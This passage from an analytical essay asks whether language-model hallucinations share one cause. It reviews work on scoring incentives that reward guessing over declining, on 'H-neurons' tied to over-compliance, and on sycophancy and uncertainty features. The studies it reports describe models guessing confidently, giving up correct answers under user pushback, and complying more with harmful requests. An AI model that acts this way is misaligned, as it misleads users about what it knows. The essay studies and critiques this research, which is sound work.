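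The first premise has some support, since associated hallucinations share much of their recall process with correct answers, and Elbadry and colleagues found similar MLP contributions to stale and invented answers. The second is safe to assume for any model that answers without looking things up. The argument depends most on the third, because a model that declined to answer whenever its basis was poor would avoid many of these errors. The fourth follows from the earlier argument that the user's categories can't be purely internal.

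### Why training produces guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known defence of the third premise in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, the stage where a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage would lead to errors even if every training text were true. The proof links generating answers to an easier task, classifying a given answer as valid or not. The test for this task contains valid answers and random errors in equal numbers. Any language model can take the test if we count an answer as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible wrong answers. Then

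$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates a wrong answer, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of test items it misclassifies, and $|V|$ is the number of valid answers. The last term, $\delta$, compares the total probability that the model and the training data give to the answers above the threshold. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small.

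Suppose a model has learned nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that, so the model classifies every date as invalid. It therefore misclassifies all the valid answers, which make up half the test. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model picks a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

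For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the theory also predicts a rough minimum for how often a model will err. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate the training texts badly.

The second part of the explanation concerns later training, when developers could teach the model to decline to answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$, so guessing scores higher on average than declining whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers would score 2.7 points on average, while one that always answers "I don't know" would score none. Kalai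 and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. The expected score of a guess becomes

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, an error costs nine points. A guess that is 95% likely to be right is then worth 0.5 points on average, while one that is 80% likely to be right loses a point.

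The arithmetic is sound, but benchmarks affect a model only if developers train it in ways that raise its scores, and developers also train models to decline to answer. The argument shows an incentive to guess but doesn't establish how strongly that incentive has shaped any particular model.

It also covers the four kinds unevenly. The formula assumes that the training data contain no errors, so it doesn't apply directly to planted claims or to texts that contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues mention errors copied from training data as a separate cause but don't analyse them formally. Stale answers are also hard to fit in. According to *Innovation* (2026), the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement that the training documents could contain, so "Tom Wolf" still counts as a fact after it is out of date.

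The proposed scoring rule would probably affect stale and invented answers differently too. A model that is 95% sure of the stale answer Wolf should still give it, even when an error loses nine points, but it should stop guessing strangers' birthdays. The rule would then reduce invented answers but not stale ones, unless the model also learned to lower its confidence in answers that may have expired.

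### Neurons that predict wrong answers

An incentive to answer could create a mechanism inside the network that pushes the model to answer regardless of the circumstances. The leading candidate is a small set of *neurons*, the units that make up an MLP layer. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for neurons whose activity predicts false answers. They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it added by the length of the layer's whole output, and averaged this ratio over the tokens of the answer. They then trained a linear classifier on these averages, with a penalty that pushes most weights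 to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons", about 35 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma-3-4B.

The table shows how accurately the classifier recognized false answers, compared with one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The last column shows results for questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine.

| Model | H-neurons per million | TriviaQA: H-neurons / random | Nonexistent subjects: H-neurons / random |
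|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 350 | 78% / 62% | 91% / 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10 | 81% / 61% | 87% / 57% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 | 77% / 62% | 72% / 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 180 | 84% / 65% | 96% / 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 70% / 56% | 43% / 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 83% / 68% | 97% / 70% |

Familiarity may explain part of this too, since the two groups of questions weren't matched for how famous their subjects were. Questions about nonexistent subjects can't show whether it does, because those subjects are the least familiar of all.

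Next, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and ran four other tests. These measured how often a model accepted a false premise (such as a question about a cat's feathers), followed a passage that contradicted what it had learned, dropped a right answer when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", or complied with a harmful request. All four rates generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The increases weren't always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, giving in to the user became more common and then less common as the factor rose.

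The best internal evidence for a shared failure comes from Gao and colleagues. They selected neurons using models' errors on plain trivia questions, but scaling those neurons also changed how often the models accepted falsehoods from the prompt.

The neurons also seem to form during pretraining. Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers to the base versions of the models, which had no chat training. The AUROC was above chance for all six, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models. In most of the models, chat training had changed the weights of these neurons less than those of other neurons. Gao and colleagues suggest that the neurons arise because next-token training rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true. But the base-model test shows only that the neurons predict errors. The scaling experiments used chat models, so the neurons' effect on compliance could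 still depend on later training.

### Falsehood or compliance

Gao and colleagues call the effect "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. They don't describe the neurons as encoding falsehood. The harmful requests support this reading, since a model can comply by giving accurate instructions for making a weapon without saying anything false. The four tests didn't check whether scaling the neurons affects how a model uses accurate passages.

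If the neurons drove falsehood in general, switching them off should make a model's answers to plain questions more accurate. Two later studies found no such improvement. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), switching off the selected neurons in three models changed the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), switching off nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%.

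Cavus and colleagues treat this drop as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but if the neurons caused falsehood, the effect should have gone the other way. Their scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so some of the drop could come from extra refusals, which would fit the compliance reading. Both studies selected their own neurons with slightly different methods, so neither is an exact replication of the original.

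As with truth probes, neurons that predict an error well may have little influence on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that the way a feature's activity varies with a behaviour does not in general determine the effect of changing that feature. In one example, they had Gemma-2-9B complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature most strongly associated with the task hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. They picked this example after the main analysis, but it is consistent with the overall results. Predictions based on association got the direction of a feature's effect right in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions based on the model's gradients.

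There is probably no single set of H-neurons, either. Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on three question sets and got nine, eight and four neurons in Gemma 3 4B. No neuron was selected all three times. In the diagnostic runs, 19 of 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had left out, so the selection is partly arbitrary. But a classifier trained on one question set still did better than chance on the others, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.87. The signal therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, and a classifier can detect it from different small subsets of them.

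Vaddi and Vaddi found much worse transfer across a more varied set of six tasks. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others, and they conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature. That conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. The tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgements and spotting vulnerable code, and a wrong answer to any of these differs from a factual error, such as a false answer about a football coach. Some of the test sets were also small, with as few as 26 answers.

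Over-compliance may cover more than one kind of failure. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes failures to refuse as a shift toward generating step-by-step actions, but sycophancy as a broad weakening of independent evaluation. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike et al., 2026) reports little overlap between a direction for sycophancy and directions others had found for truthfulness.

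Pandey found that sycophancy and other falsehoods share attention heads. Many of these heads were also important when the model was prompted to lie, and when it agreed or disagreed with opinions that have no right answer. For opinions, however, the heads wrote in a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual errors (absolute cosine below 0.14), so the same component can carry different information in different tasks. Chen and colleagues, who traced the heads that carry a user's stated opinion, object that Pandey found the shared heads by comparing right opinions with wrong ones. The heads therefore probably respond to truth rather than to the user's opinion. If so, they help the model register an error, and their overlap doesn't show that the errors have a common cause.

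A more direct test would turn down the H-neurons and count all four kinds of false answer, along with true answers from memory and from accurate documents. If all four kinds of false answer fell by similar proportions while both kinds of true answer held steady, the neurons would be a good candidate for the source of a shared failure. If the model also stopped using accurate documents, they would look like neurons for compliance. Wolf-type answers matter most because nobody has tested whether these neurons affect them.

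### Whether doubt and error share features

A shared failure might instead involve a single internal variable, such as uncertainty, that rises whenever the model lacks a good basis for its answer. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features associated with uncertainty are also associated with error. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B thousands of multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and measured the entropy of each model's probabilities for the four options. They kept only the most and least confident quarters of the answers, and split each quarter into right and wrong answers.

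They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active in one group than in another, and switched some of them off. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Type of feature | More active for | Number | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Uncertain right answers than confident right ones | 700 | The most damaging single feature lowered accuracy by 10.2 points |
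| Incorrectness | Confident wrong answers than confident right ones | 255 | 68% of the 137 tested had almost no effect on accuracy |
| Both | Both of the above | 102 | Switching off a chosen 55 raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut entropy from 0.82 to 0.21 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct internal phenomena. The pattern was similar in Gemma, but two parts of the evidence are weaker than they look.

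The incorrectness features may be mostly noise. Llama's autoencoders contain about a million features, and the researchers used the usual 5% significance threshold without correcting for the number of tests. The incorrectness features predicted errors barely better than chance. Only 7.5% of them kept their label when the researchers split answers at the median entropy instead of comparing the highest and lowest quarters, and most of the others moved into the "both" group. If many of these features differed between the groups only by chance, that would explain why switching them off did nothing.

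The contrast between the first and last rows depends on how Patel and colleagues chose the features. They chose the 55 in the last row because switching off each one alone reduced entropy without lowering accuracy. When they required only lower entropy, 86 of the same 102 features qualified, and switching those off lowered accuracy by 10.8 points. Features of the "both" type are therefore not harmful as a group.

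A model's confidence can change enormously while its accuracy hardly changes. This counts against the simplest version of the shared-failure view, which holds that every false answer is a guess made under uncertainty and that more uncertainty means more errors. We would also expect this from basic arithmetic, because multiplying the scores of all four options by the same number greater than 1 makes a model more confident without changing which option scores highest.

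One result slightly favours the shared view. The activity of just three "both" features predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.787, close to the 0.805 for output entropy. The best internal signal of error in this study was therefore also associated with uncertainty. Like the work on H-neurons, the study didn't separate stale or disputed answers from invented ones.

### One cause, several routes

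The conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true. The first premise covers true answers as well as false ones, so if sharing the next-token computation were enough to make two false answers the same failure, true answers would count as that failure too.

A common cause in training doesn't support the idea of one underlying failure either, because one incentive can lead to errors that arise in different ways. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 across ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a later model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and got 1. This kind of reasoning can't reveal a birthday that was never in the training data. In both cases the model answers when it should have declined, but to answer correctly it would need a better procedure for counting letters and a missing fact for the birthday.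 Kalai and colleagues list several causes of error, including missing patterns in the data, poor models, unusual questions and false training texts.

Their proof also doesn't depend on how the model works inside. It applies to any system that learns a probability distribution over text, including the simple word-counting models of the 1980s. That generality makes the proof useful for predicting errors, but it also means the proof can't show that two errors share a mechanism inside a transformer.

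A common final step is a more promising candidate, since a model always finishes by dividing probability among several possible tokens. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves that when components of a model disagree about the next token, combining their predictions can produce more confidence than the components supplied. Karpowicz presents three such results for different settings and explicitly does not claim that they describe one universal mechanism. The extra confidence can also accompany a correct answer, so its presence doesn't show that an answer is false.

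Researchers can also change one kind of error without changing another, even when both share a last step. Blocking attention to a planted document can stop a model from answering "Cape Town", but it can't affect the answer "Tom Wolf" when the prompt contains no document.

The shared-failure view better explains why a model answers at all than why it gives a particular false answer. A model may invent a father or a research paper for the same reason, that nothing made it decline to answer. Even this explanation doesn't extend easily to Wolf, since the model could still give that answer if its mechanism for declining unfamiliar questions worked perfectly.
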